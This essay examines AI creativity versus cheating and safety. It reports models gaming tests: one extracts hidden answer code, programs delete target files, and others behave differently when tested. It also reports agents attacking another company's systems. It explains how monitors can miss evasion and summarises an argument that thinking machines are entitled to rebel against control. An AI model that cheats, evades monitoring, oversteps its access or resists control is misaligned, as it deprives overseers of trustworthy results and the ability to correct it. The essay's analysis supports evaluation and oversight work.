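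METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up.

The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two within the rules, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the six attempts. METR's real figures differed even more:

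| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work.

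Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much acceptable work the model will do. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so the lowest figure could underestimate its ability. Someone worried about what a model can do by breaking rules would learn more from the cases where it cheated successfully. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

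The problem extends beyond scores. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

### Playing dead in the test

METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour because the cheating and concealment were fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents. This suggests that the monitoring would also catch worse misbehaviour. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

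Suppose a monitor catches 90 violations one year and nine the next. The model may have committed 100 violations and then 10, with the monitor catching 90% each year. Or it may have committed 100 both years, with the monitor catching 90% and then 9%. The number of detected violations is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the model committed fewer.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria that shows how the second can happen without anyone planning it. Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. At first the copying rate stayed level, but then it rose again. The programs had evolved not to copy at all when given the inputs he always used in the test. Because he deleted only programs that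 copied faster during the test, those that were fast only outside it survived.

Ofria tried giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs then only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so they could still pass the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each line of descent during normal running and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors. For a language model, the equivalent is to monitor its real work as well as its performance on tests. METR argues that testing a model before release can't establish whether it has merely become better at evading monitors, because establishing that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

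Outsiders also have to trust the testers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Inventions and violations

If we call every unexpected route to a high score cheating, we rule out most inventions as well. In another experiment in the collection, a program searched for fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk while varying how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the program found that the simulated robot could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, but they discuss a similar case alongside exploited bugs. In that case, researchers had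 disabled a robot arm's gripper so it couldn't open or close, and the search found a way to hit a box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers open and the arm could hold it.

One way to separate inventions from violations is by the designer's intent. This works well for the sorting program, since nobody who wants a list sorted wants an empty list. But a designer can't have had any intention about a method she never imagined, so we have to ask what she would say once she understood it. Her answer may depend on why she set the limit. A factory owner would be delighted if an arm managed to grip after its gripper broke by accident, but the same movement would be a serious violation if she had disabled the gripper to protect somebody's hand. A designer's intent can also be bad, so a machine that carries it out faithfully may still not deserve anyone else's trust.

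Stated rules are easier to apply because everyone can read them beforehand, and METR's definition relies partly on them. But rules are always incomplete. An evolutionary search once designed a system of lenses that met every formal specification and outperformed the best known designs by a factor of two, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. The designers hadn't ruled this out because they hadn't imagined anyone would propose it.

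Cheating breaks rules about what is allowed, whereas transformational creativity only requires breaking rules about what is thought possible. Kekulé broke a rule of this second kind when he proposed that benzene was a ring. A machine could therefore, in principle, transform chemistry without cheating by reading hidden answers.

Some violations harm people who neither designed the system nor wrote its rules. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament played on an infinite board. One program had evolved to open with an extremely distant move. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The move was arguably legal on an infinite board, and the aim was to win, but the other students could reasonably object.

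A third answer is that a solution is acceptable if those it affects would approve. They would have to accept how they were treated, even if they disliked the result, as Lee Sedol presumably disliked losing to AlphaGo. They can only judge their treatment if they know what happened. Zeng similarly argues that effects on people should guide a creative machine's choices from the start, and that ethics can't just be a filter applied to finished work. This is sensible, but a machine may affect thousands of people, and people disagree about what is acceptable.

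The three answers give different verdicts:

| Case | Did it achieve what the designer wanted? | Did it keep to the stated rules? | Could those affected accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks on its elbows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting program returns an empty list | No | Yes | No |
| Lens 20 metres thick | No | Yes | Not as a usable lens |
| Distant move crashes the opponents | Yes, if she only wanted wins | Arguably | Probably not |
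| Model extracts the hidden answer | No | No | No |

A designer should want a yes in all three columns. Since she often can't answer the questions in advance, she needs the system to reveal any strange method before she relies on the result. Disclosure can even make an exploit useful. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The software got perfect scores by creating forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded the forces as zero. This would have been a disaster on a real carrier, but Feldt found the error because he looked into the suspiciously good scores, and his experience led to ideas about using evolution to test software.

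### Minds that no one can control

Everything so far assumes that the system keeps the same goal, even if its designer has misunderstood it. Deutsch rejects fixed objectives for thinking machines. He argues that nobody could prove from such a machine's starting state which thoughts it will never have, and that the only way to find out is to run it.

He concludes that we should not try to control it as we control a chess program. Building a machine that could not help pursuing one goal would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. He thinks such a machine would be morally entitled to rebel, and he expects that sooner or later some would. In an earlier essay, which Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He accepts that thinking machines could be very dangerous, exactly as people are. His remedy is to give them full human rights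 and membership of an open society.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a less hopeful thesis, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If he is right, a brilliant machine might have no goal except turning the planet into paper clips, and we couldn't judge its kindness by its inventiveness. Giving it rights might only help it make paper clips. Bostrom claims that intelligence alone wouldn't rule out such a machine, not that one is likely.

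Deutsch replies that forcing creativity into a single channel impairs it, so a mind obsessed with paper clips would be bad at overcoming difficulties it hadn't foreseen. His evidence is a speculative account of prehistory in which cultures suppressed new ideas, which isn't the same as giving people one overriding aim. Someone with a single aim can still be very inventive in pursuing it. A machine could also do a great deal of harm before it met a problem it couldn't solve.

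Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about whether the comfort from the chess example can ever apply. Somebody who discovered the goal of Bostrom's machine could predict the general result, though perhaps too late to change it. Deutsch's machine might have a different goal next year, so you would have to rely on its character and its reasons for cooperating, as you do with people. He admits that some thinking machines would be criminals, as some people are.

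We can still limit what a machine does, even if we can't prove what it will never think. The melody program can output only eight notes, however clever the process that chooses them. But limits also make a machine less useful. An agent that can only write melodies can't book a train, and each tool that a developer gives it makes it harder to list everything it might do.

### What a checker can settle

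You can use a result from a system you don't trust if you can check it yourself. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, which passes on one of several input signals according to an address. The solutions used so few rules that he and his colleagues suspected an exploit. They tested the solutions on every possible case and found no errors. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the fixed order in which the software applied them.

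Testing every case is feasible only for small problems. A multiplexer with a three-bit address and eight signals has 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible input combinations, but each additional input bit doubles that number. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Many of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which matter more than OpenAI's reputation because once Lean accepts a proof, it makes no difference how strange the model that wrote it is.

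Somebody still has to state correctly what the proof should show. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof about all numbers of a certain kind, but mistakenly defines the kind so that no number belongs to it. The statement is then true because there are no exceptions, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it. The empty list passed the sorting test for the same reason, since it has no numbers that could be out of order. The researchers who tested the sorting program could have prevented this by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Those two conditions fully define sorting, but for many other tasks nobody can write a complete list of conditions.

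Checking a result also doesn't reveal what the system did to get it. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the target output stored in files. One program deleted the files, and then it and many others received perfect scores. Even if a proof is valid, checking it doesn't reveal whether an agent broke into another computer to get the resources to find it.

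Some fields have correct answers that are expensive to check. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The proposed structures scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them seriously. In this case an expert can judge a structure without anyone having to dig, and if experts disagreed, digging could settle the question.

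Readers can check whether a novel's plot contradicts itself or whether its author copied a chapter, but whether the novel is good remains a matter of judgement, and a language-model judge may reward nonsense. A developer can use independent readers and keep their opinions out of the training, but she can never get the kind of guarantee that Lean provides for a proof. An unreliable judge of poems may do little damage, but people also have to rely on judgement to assess business strategies and proposed laws, where a persuasive mistake could harm many people.

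### When it matters whether the creativity is genuine

Whether a system is creative affects who deserves the credit. In 1999 Peter Bentley and a group of musicians and developers evolved short dance tracks, scoring each one by its resemblance to number-one hits. A musician chose and combined the best. Their label's contract with Universal Music required them to hide the source, because Universal's chief executive thought no one would want to buy computer-generated music. The team deserves the credit if the program was only a tool, like a synthesiser, but if the program was creative, they took credit for its work. Either way, buyers who cared how the music was made had a reason to want to know.

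The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that machines could make credible promises, because software that people can copy and restore has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware and has to share the original's possessions, so a court could fine it. He also thinks that fear is mostly not why moral agents keep promises. This exchange is about machines that own things and understand promises. A fine would have no effect on a current model that has no money of its own, so the people who build and use it have to answer for what it does. Even if a future machine could share the blame, those people might still be responsible too, as an employer may be for an employee's actions.

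Whether a machine has moral standing, meaning that we owe it something for its own sake, depends more on creativity in some views than in others. Deutsch holds that anything that can create new explanations is a person and should have a person's rights, while giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but harms nobody. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but that on stricter definitions being creative also requires sentience, the capacity to feel. If they are right, a machine that met the stricter definitions would have moral standing, but mainly because it could feel. We already think it is wrong to torment cows, whether or not they are creative.

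Whether a machine is really creative doesn't determine whether it is reliable or safe. A 20-metre lens is useless in a camera whether or not its designer was really creative. Sims's creatures were only optimising when they fell over, so the fact that a machine is "only optimising" is no reason to trust it. Creativity is no reason to trust it either, since people can use creativity to mislead, as in creative accounting. Zeng's definition requires a genuinely creative machine to work within human values and remain accountable to people. But we would have to establish that a machine was accountable before we could call it creative, so calling it creative would give us no further reassurance.

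Some philosophers think genuine creativity requires the ability to change one's own goals, and that ability does affect safety. Franceschelli and Musolesi are wary of agents that set their own goals, but they favour making agents' results more original. An engineer can test whether an agent has drifted from its task without deciding whether it is creative. For example, she can give it a month's work on bicycle covers, record what it spends its time on, and see whether it is still working on bicycle covers at the end.
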